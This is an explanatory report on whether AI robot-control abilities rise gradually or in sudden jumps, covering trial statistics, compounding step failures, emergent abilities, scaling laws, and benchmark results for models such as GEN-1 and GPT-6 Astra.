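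A second attempt must also have a fresh chance of success. *Remember What Changes the Odds* (2026) proves that a policy with no randomness repeats its mistake if the failure leaves its input unchanged. Real retries fall between a fresh chance and a certain repeat. In *RoboARCade* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that control robots, an attempt that used a wrong approach was followed by another wrong approach 38–76% of the time, depending on the model and its inputs. After an attempt that was merely imprecise, the figure was 15–21%. The last column of the table is therefore optimistic for a robot that tends to repeat its mistakes, and a new model that recovers from mistakes could produce a jump even if its first attempts are no better.

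### How a few trials create or hide a jump

Researchers often run only 10 or 20 robot trials per task. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are compatible with a result. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses this form of it, where p̂ is the observed rate, n the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With ten successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 83%, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field.

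Suppose a new model raises the true success rate from 50% to 60%, and researchers test each model 20 times. The new model has about a 13% chance of seeming at least 30 points better, which many people would call a breakthrough, and about a 32% chance of seeming no better. *Physical AI* calculates that researchers need about 356 independent trials per model to distinguish rates of 60% and 70% reliably. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 per task, which narrows the uncertainty for rates near 50% from about 30 points either way to about 10.

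Small tests are especially misleading when robots rarely complete the whole task. A robot with a 60% success rate per step completes a ten-step task about 0.6% of the time. In 20 trials it will most likely score zero, and so will a robot with a 30% success rate per step. The test therefore has almost no chance of detecting the large improvement from 30% to 60%.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

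Some jumps remain even when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, as models are trained. The models did no better than guessing until their loss on ordinary text fell below a certain point, after which their performance improved. The same turning point appeared in the probability of the right answer and in the Brier score, neither of which has a threshold.

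Some jumps may instead reflect luck in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They trained hundreds of networks that differed only in their random starting point. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly couldn't. The groups remained separate when the researchers measured the highest loss on any digit instead of accuracy.

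As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher who trained one network per size could get a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the starting points. One change was still abrupt, since a network needed at least two layers to do the longer sums, however wide it was. But that minimum was well below the size at which most networks succeeded. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split between successful and unsuccessful runs when they partly reset the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B in 80 separate runs and trained it on a mixture containing 10% exam questions. Much of that split came from whether the model had learned to answer in the required format, which is a less interesting ability than the one the exam is meant to measure.

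There is also good evidence of abrupt change within a single training run. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Durs" was followed by "leys" before, the head raises the probability of "leys" the next time "Durs" appears. It relies on an earlier head that adds information about the previous token to each token, and it works even on sequences that were not in the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured how much easier the 500th token of a text was to predict than the 50th. The difference in loss was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period as the increase.

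The change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall training curve, even though loss is a smooth measure. One-layer networks, which can't normally form induction heads, did not improve in this way until Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that they could form them. Removing the heads from small models took away much of the benefit those models got from earlier text. For large models the evidence is only a correlation, with as few as 15 saved copies per training run. If the heads have the same role in large models, GPT-3's ability to pick up a rotated map from a few examples may depend on heads that formed quite suddenly. But the link between word and scene in Wu and colleagues' networks strengthened over thousands of steps.

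The timing of an abrupt change can be predictable. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a simplified Transformer, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long.

Delayed generalisation, or "grokking", is another case. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small datasets generated by a rule. Some networks memorised the training examples, performed at chance on new ones for a long time, and then learned to get the new ones right. The delay depends heavily on the training set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images and language, where it doesn't usually occur, and removed it on rule-based data. They trace the delay to a mismatch in how training loss and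 test loss vary with the overall size of the network's weights.

### Jumps inside a smooth curve

A smooth curve can also result from sudden learning. If a network learned a hundred skills, each instantly but at evenly spaced times during training, its average score would rise almost in a straight line.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such skills in a small Transformer that was learning to add three-digit numbers. They first grouped the digits of the answers by how the loss on each fell during training. This separated the hundreds from the tens but did not isolate the digits that require carrying a 1, which made up at most 51% of any group. They then split each change in loss into parts due to movement in different directions in the network's parameters, and grouped the digits again for each direction. In one of these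 new groups, 97% of the digits required carrying. About a third of the groups showed a sharp change after the ordinary loss had levelled off. In a larger network trained on Wikipedia, they found similar groups for points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause.

Whether these abilities are sudden is debatable. The total loss on the digits that involve carrying fell fairly smoothly, so the network's answers improved less abruptly than the contribution of that one direction did. Both networks were also tiny by current standards, with 9 and 40 million parameters. But the method could find changes that don't show up in an average, perhaps including the point at which a network first connects a word with an image.

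### Why the jump can matter anyway

A robot that completes seven steps out of ten and drops the plate is no use to someone who wants the table cleared. A person has to stand next to a robot that succeeds 35% of the time, but might leave the room if the success rate rises to 90%. That change is real and matters to the user even if each step has improved by only a few points. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want from a system.

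However, the success rate of the whole task is a poor measure of grounding, because it depends on everything else the robot has to do as well as on the connection between word and object. A better grip could raise the rate from 35% to 90% without changing the model's connection between "tomato sauce" and the bottle.

### Telling the cases apart

The first thing to measure is how often each step succeeds among the trials that reach it. Published figures often measure something else. For example, *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports the share of all trials that complete each stage. If 18 of 20 trials complete the first stage and 9 complete the second, these shares are 90% and 45%, but the robot succeeded in half its attempts at the second stage. If the success rate for every step rises gradually from one model to the next while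 the rate for the whole task jumps, compounding explains the jump. If the rate for only one step jumps, it matters what that step involves. A jump in how often the robot reaches for the right bottle might be evidence of how the model grounds the word, whereas a jump in how often it closes the gripper successfully wouldn't be.

Partial credit, both within a step and across the task, helps show steady improvement. *RESETTLE* (2026) gives a robot a third of a point each for picking up a spoon, scooping a bean with it and dropping the bean into a bowl. Graded scores also save time. In one example from the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), establishing a difference between policies takes 80 trials by counting successes but 18 with a continuous score. For a multiple-choice question, the equivalent of a graded score is the probability the model gives the right answer. *From Approximation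 to Emergence* also recommends looking at easy and hard items separately, since mixing them can produce an apparent threshold.

Two models are never enough to distinguish a sudden jump from steady improvement. Researchers also need models of several sizes in between, or copies saved during training, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that they need several training runs at each size. Few groups do this with real robots. Testing six sizes, with five training runs each and 100 trials per run, would take 3,000 trials, or 100 hours if each trial lasted two minutes.

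The trials also have to use different objects. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. Two hundred attempts with one cup give an accurate success rate for that cup, but they can't show whether or when a model learned to connect the word "cup" with cups in general.

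## Has robot capability risen gradually or in jumps?

When researchers increase a robot's training data by measured amounts, its performance usually rises gradually. Claims of sudden jumps come mostly from companies comparing a new model with an older one, and the two models tend to differ in several ways. Some of these jumps shrink when researchers give partial credit or measure the success rate for each step of a task, but others remain.

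### More rooms and more objects

The most thorough study of this kind, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), measured how well a robot performs in unfamiliar rooms and with unfamiliar objects. Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, which records a person's movements in a form a robot arm can copy. They trained policies on these demonstrations and ran them more than 15,000 times on a real arm.

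In one task, the robot had to grasp a drinking bottle, tip it over a mug and set it down on a red coaster. In another, it had to pick up a computer mouse and place it on a mouse pad. Testers gave up to 3 points per step, and the researchers divided the total by the maximum, so a perfect run scores 1. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 rooms, each with its own object, and gave every policy 80 trials in eight new rooms with new objects. The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

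1 − score = β Xᵅ

Here X is the number of room-object pairs, β is the shortfall with a single pair, and α is a negative number that determines how fast the shortfall shrinks as pairs are added. For the mouse task, a policy trained on 32 pairs scored about 0.93, and the fitted curve predicts 0.99 with 1,191 pairs. These figures give an α of about −0.5, so four times as many pairs would roughly halve the shortfall.

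A curve like this has no threshold, but the fit uses only six points, and the prediction for 1,191 pairs goes far beyond them. Six points were also too few to tell whether some errors would remain however many rooms the researchers added.

More demonstrations in the same rooms soon stopped helping. With 32 pairs, performance levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. Policies trained on 32 pairs succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials on four tasks in new rooms. Four people collected all the data for two of those tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, in one afternoon.

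Each policy learned a single task and received no instructions, so the study provides no evidence about how words are grounded. Much of the improvement seems to come from better perception. A larger image network raised the score on the bottle task from 0.66 to 0.90, while enlarging the network that generates movements brought no improvement.

### More hours of recordings

*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) extends the comparison to 25 tasks and a model that follows instructions. As the training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, the success rate and the average progress through each task both rose steadily, with no jump that compounding would need to explain. The trends were similar on three types of robot.

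*Scaling Laws for Pre-Training Agents and World Models* (Pearce et al.) also reports power laws, for both imitation learning and world models (networks that predict how a scene will change). The coefficients depended heavily on the task, the network's design and how it divides data into tokens, so a curve fitted to one robot model is a poor guide to another.

Most of these studies add variety to the data and test the robot in new settings. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) calls this "breadth" and treats it as largely separate from the "depth" needed for high-precision tasks. A robot could get steadily better at finding cups in new kitchens while hardly improving at inserting a plug.

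### Does a robot model have to reach a certain size?

In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist AI claimed to have found a threshold in model size. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that a model with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in training, while models with 6 and 7 billion parameters continued to improve. The company calls the small model's behaviour "ossification" and the difference between the models a "phase transition". Its dataset contained 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation in homes, warehouses and workplaces.

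The company measured how far each predicted movement was from the recorded one, on a task it had left out of training. Compounding can't explain the result, because each prediction is scored separately and a near miss adds little to the error. But three model sizes are too few to establish a threshold, especially with none between 1 and 6 billion parameters. The three curves would also look like this if larger models simply stopped improving later than smaller ones.

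*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) compares models with 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters and finds that size mattered less than the amount of data. Xiaomi used about 20,000 hours of recordings for these experiments, less than a tenth of Generalist AI's total. This doesn't contradict the GEN-0 result, because even Xiaomi's smallest model may not have reached its limit with that little data.

Prediction error can also be misleading. In one of Lin and colleagues' comparisons, the policy with the higher error did better on the real arm, scoring 0.90 against 0.72. Generalist AI did run blind tests on real robots, but these compared amounts of training data, not model sizes.

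For data, the company reports gradual improvement, following the curve

error = (D_c / D)ᵅ

where D is the number of recorded trajectories, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would lower the error by about a fifth. The same post therefore describes a jump with model size and a smooth curve with data.

In October 2026, *Physical AI* still listed the GEN-0 findings as a company blog post without peer review. Reproducing them would require a similar collection of recordings, and the post contains no offer to share the original recordings.

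### From 64% to 99%

Five months later, Generalist AI's *GEN-1* reported a much more visible change. The table gives the company's self-reported success rates, in per cent, for the three tasks on which it compares all three systems.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2 | 50 | 99 |
| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |
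| Average | 19 | 64 | 99 |

Compounding accounts for some of this. If servicing the vacuum cleaner took ten steps, each with the same independent chance of success, the three rates would correspond to 68%, 93% and 99.9% per step. The task's success rate rose by 48 points and then 49, but most of the improvement per step would have come with GEN-0.

Recovering from mistakes could account for much of the rest. A robot that succeeds at 93% of its steps and can retry each failed step once would complete about 96% of ten-step runs, even if its first attempts got no better. Generalist AI reports that GEN-1 recovers this way. For example, when a washer slips in its grip, the robot puts the washer down and grasps it again or uses its other hand.

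For a factory, the change is still large, since failures on the vacuum task fell from one run in two to one in a hundred. The company also describes a robot packing blocks 1,800 times in a row without intervention. If failures were independent, a streak that long would be very unlikely at a true success rate below about 99.8%, unless the company picked its best run from many.

The comparison can't show what caused the improvement. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, the dataset grew from 270,000 to about 500,000 hours, but the company also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways of running the model. The company describes GEN-1 as a system that includes more than the trained network. Adding the changes one at a time would show whether any of them produced a jump.

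### Learning from one demonstration

In August 2026, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* made a stronger claim about a new ability. The model receives a demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds as part of its input, then attempts the task without any change to its parameters. On ten short tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten small parameter updates, using five minutes of demonstrations per task, it succeeded 83% of the time.

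Errors have little room to compound in short tasks, but the post doesn't establish that the ability appeared suddenly. The model's prediction error kept falling during more than eight months of training. Over the same period, the number of updates it needed to learn a new task fell from hundreds to tens and then to one, and the company tried using none only after that. This looks like gradual improvement that eventually reached zero updates. Testing copies saved in different months on the same ten tasks, without updates, would show whether success rose gradually or jumped from zero.

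Generalist concludes that adaptation takes almost no extra effort "past a certain threshold of pretraining", but gives no measurement of where that threshold lies. humanoid.guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* reports that the company's announcement on X came without independent validation.

When GEN-1.5 follows a demonstration instead of an instruction, it can copy how a person opens a jar without connecting the movement to the word "open". A sudden improvement in copying would therefore not be a sudden improvement in grounding words.

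### Learning from recordings of people

Another claimed threshold concerns the variety of a model's training data. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model π0.5 could learn new behaviour from recordings of people. Most of the researchers work for Physical Intelligence, which developed π0.5.

People wore cameras on their heads and wrists while they did household tasks. Software tracked 17 points on each hand and converted the hand's path into a path for a robot gripper. The software couldn't reliably estimate how open a hand was, so the converted data didn't include when to open or close the gripper. The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 on equal amounts of human recordings and related robot demonstrations.

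Each test required something that appeared only in the human recordings. For example, the robot demonstrations showed how to put eggs in a carton, but only the human recordings showed eggs being sorted by colour. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Task | Shown only in the human recordings | Robot data alone | Robot and human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen used in the test | 32 | 71 |
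| Tidying a dresser | The home used in the test | 25 | 50 |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53 | 63 |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57 | 78 |

Three to five hours of recordings per task were enough for these gains. But when Kareer and colleagues varied the robot data used in pretraining, they found that the human recordings helped only once the robot data covered enough scenes, tasks and types of robot. They call this an emergent ability.

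Compounding could create such a threshold. Suppose the human recordings raise the chance of choosing the right carton from 50% to 80% for every robot. A clumsy robot that places only 10% of the eggs would go from getting 5% of all eggs into the right carton to 8%. A skilled robot that places 90% would go from 45% to 72%. The recordings would seem almost useless to the clumsy robot and very useful to the skilled one, although both learned the same thing from them. To rule this out, researchers could count only the eggs the robot placed and compare the share in the right carton at each level of pretraining.

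Some evidence suggests that the change inside the network was gradual. As pretraining became more varied, the model's representations of human and robot recordings overlapped more. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers judged the overlap by eye from t-SNE maps.

This claim has had more scrutiny than those about the GEN models. Kareer and colleagues published the paper in the proceedings of the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference. However, *H2R emergence*, a set of reading notes, points out that they released neither code nor data, which makes the work hard for outsiders to reproduce. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), acknowledges that emergence is perhaps controversial even for language models. In April 2026, the company nevertheless described a later model, π0.7, as a "step-change in generalization".

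### GPT-6 Astra

The most surprising recent result came from GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. Researchers soon began using it to control robots. Earlier general-purpose models usually chose steps for other software to carry out, as in SayCan, but Astra can specify the gripper's positions itself (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

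General models had done poorly at much easier robot tasks less than a year before. In late 2025, researchers asked several of them to run errands with a robot vacuum cleaner, using simple commands such as moving forward or turning. Jacobs reports in *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* that the best model completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people.

Astra's best-known result is on *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark whose simulated part has 42 tasks for a two-armed robot. Five groups of tasks test generalisation, precision, long tasks, memory and "open" instructions. The open instructions were not in the robot's training data, but the skills they require were in it.

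*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes one way of connecting the model to the simulator:

1. Astra studies ten demonstrations of the task, except in the open group.
2. It receives images from three cameras and readings of the arms' positions, but not the true positions of the objects.
3. It outputs a target position and angle for each gripper, and whether the gripper should be open or closed.
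4. The robot moves towards the target for up to ten control steps, or 0.4 seconds, and Astra receives new images.

The next table comes from a different evaluation, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026). Each cell shows a partial score out of 100, followed by the percentage of runs that completed the whole task. DM0.5 and G0.5 are specialised robot models, and GPT-5.5 is an earlier general model from OpenAI.

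| Model | Average | Generalisation | Precision | Long tasks | Memory | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.0 / 22.5 | 33.4 / 30.5 | 12.7 / 4.0 | 21.5 / 8.3 | 43.0 / 38.7 | 34.4 / 31.0 |
| DM0.5 | 24.9 / 19.3 | 15.8 / 11.0 | 24.8 / 16.8 | 33.7 / 19.5 | 47.7 / 47.4 | 2.4 / 2.1 |
| G0.5 | 20.2 / 14.9 | 18.5 / 12.8 | 28.3 / 20.4 | 44.1 / 32.3 | 8.6 / 7.3 | 1.7 / 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.1 / 0.9 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.5 / 0.0 | 1.7 / 1.7 | 2.9 / 2.8 |

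### Was Astra a jump, and in what?

Compounding over a whole task doesn't explain the difference between GPT-5.5 and Astra. If it did, GPT-5.5 would have earned partial credit for the early stages of many tasks, but its partial score was only 1.1. Luck doesn't explain the difference either, since both models had 50 runs on each of the 42 tasks.

A threshold in grasping might still explain part of the jump. If a model misjudges an object's position by 5 cm, the gripper misses it, but an error of 1 cm may be small enough for a firm grip. Steady improvement in judging positions would then look like a sudden ability to pick things up. Researchers could check this by measuring the position error in centimetres for several general models released between GPT-5.5 and Astra.

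Astra's lead over the specialised models depends largely on the open tasks, where it completes 31% and the specialised models complete about 2%. DM0.5 leads on the average of the other four partial scores, with 30.5 to Astra's 27.6. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* similarly concludes that Astra's top rank depended on the mix of tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and poorly on inserting tubes into a rack.

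The specialised models' failure on open tasks fits the earlier evidence that VLAs often repeat a practised task instead of following a new instruction. Astra seems to have improved most at working out what an unfamiliar instruction requires and roughly where to move, but it is much less precise than the best specialised models. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that another group found the same strengths and weaknesses when it tested Astra on RoboDojo.

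Astra is also very slow. Williams reports that it pauses for seconds before its next movement. RoboDojo limits control steps, so a model can score well despite long pauses. In the set-up described above, the longest tasks allow 1,900 steps, which is 76 seconds of movement and at least 190 decisions. If each decision took five seconds, the robot would spend almost 16 minutes waiting.

Better control software can reduce the delay without any change to the model. A group called Robocurve tested whether Astra could stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls, taking a median of 16.6 minutes. After the group let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in 10 of 10, with a median of 4 minutes. The samples are small, but someone who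 saw only the two success rates might have thought the model had improved.

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes another approach, in which the robot model π0.5 proposes each movement and Astra accepts or corrects it. Over 50 runs, the robot followed π0.5 for 85.6% of control steps.

Roboticists disagree about where this will lead. In interviews with Williams, Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement, but Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board a robot.

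### Success rates since Astra

Astra didn't lead RoboDojo for long. The Chinese company Robotera reports an average success rate of 32.3% for its model VPP2 (Le Fil Robotique, *Le modèle d'action du monde VPP2 de Robotera domine RoboDojo*, 2026). Another developer, Simate, also claims first place. Even by Robotera's figures, the best model fails about two-thirds of the time on these tasks.

Rates for zero-shot control, in which the robot attempts tasks without fine-tuning or demonstrations, are higher on some other sets of tasks. Robotera reports 58.5% for VPP2 on ten kinds of task with real robot arms, such as stacking, folding and pouring, compared with 40% for π0.5. WALL-OSS-1.0, another robot model, has a reported rate of 55.1% over 312 tasks. These figures come from the developers and cover different tasks, so they don't show whether VPP2 or WALL-OSS-1.0 is better, or how fast the field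 is improving.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, ran an independent comparison in which nine general models wrote code for a simulated humanoid robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task before the scored attempts in unfamiliar scenes. Laurente-Ticong reports the scores, which include partial credit. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0. Five other models, from three companies, scored between 45 and 58, so there is no longer a clear divide between general models that can control a robot and those that can't.

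The averages hide large differences between tasks. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes. Whenever they moved a box onto a shelf, the robot pressed it between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers. A later model that learned to grasp could improve on many of these tasks at once, which would look like a jump in household skill even though the model had learned only one new movement.

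### Is there enough robot data?

The roboticist Ken Goldberg argues that robots will improve slowly because they have far less data than language models. Language models train on trillions of words. As a rough comparison, reading just one trillion words at 250 words a minute would take about 67 million hours. Generalist AI has half a million hours of recordings, less than a hundredth of that, in what it describes as the world's largest dataset of this kind. Hours of reading and hours of movement aren't equivalent, but a large gap would remain even after a generous correction for the difference.

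The recordings are also repetitive. *Physical AI* points out that robot trajectories resemble one another so closely that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data. Repetition has diminishing value. A common formula estimates how much fresh data a repeated dataset is worth:

D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique data, R is the number of times training repeats it, and R* is a constant that determines how quickly repetition stops helping. With 1,000 unique hours and R* at 5, repeating the data ten times makes it equivalent to about 5,300 unique hours, rather than 11,000. More repeats could never raise this above 6,000. *Mind to Hand* (2025) reports that a law of this type closely predicted the validation loss of a robot model.

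There are several possible ways around the shortage. Web data already supplies much of what robots need to recognise objects and interpret instructions, as RT-2 and Astra show. It also costs far less for people to record themselves than to steer robots. Generalist AI says it pretrained GEN-1 entirely on data from devices worn by people, then used about an hour of robot data per task. According to *RoboJEPA* (2026), Dyna Robotics has trained a model on a million hours of human and robot video.

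World models can use video that contains no record of robot movements. VPP2 builds on a video generator from Alibaba. It predicts how the scene will look over the next few seconds, and a smaller network then computes the movements that would produce that result. For world models trained on robot demonstrations, *RoboJEPA* finds that prediction loss falls predictably with more parameters and data, and that planning improves as the loss falls. These results show gradual improvement, though progress could speed up considerably if video can replace robot data on a large scale.

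Robots can practice without limit in simulation, but this practice is less valuable because simulators differ from the real world. Even so, Generalist AI reports that GEN-1.5 could copy a demonstration recorded in a simulator, although its pretraining included no simulated data. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to build simulated environments and generate training data, which would make a general model useful to robotics even if it never controlled a robot directly.

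Another roboticist, Rodney Brooks, objects that the data leave out touch, and none of this fully answers him. A video of someone picking up a paper cup shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. In the experiments by Kareer and colleagues, the human recordings didn't even include the hand opening and closing. The humanoid's trouble with grasping is what we would expect if Brooks is right, although general models writing code for a simulated hand are an unfavourable test. If outsiders confirm GEN-1's results with phones and boxes, they would suggest that robots can learn some delicate tasks with little or no information about touch, but Generalist AI doesn't say exactly what its devices record.

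Hardware faults and unfamiliar surroundings also slow progress, and more data may not solve these problems. Understanding Robots describes a walking robot that could handle almost every floor until it tripped on a high-friction carpet, so its developers bought a collection of carpets for it to practise on. Some older robots from another company occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of position. Engineers tend to discover such faults one at a time, after a robot has left the laboratory. A robot that does 200 jobs a day and succeeds at 99% of them still fails about twice a day, and each failure may have a different cause.
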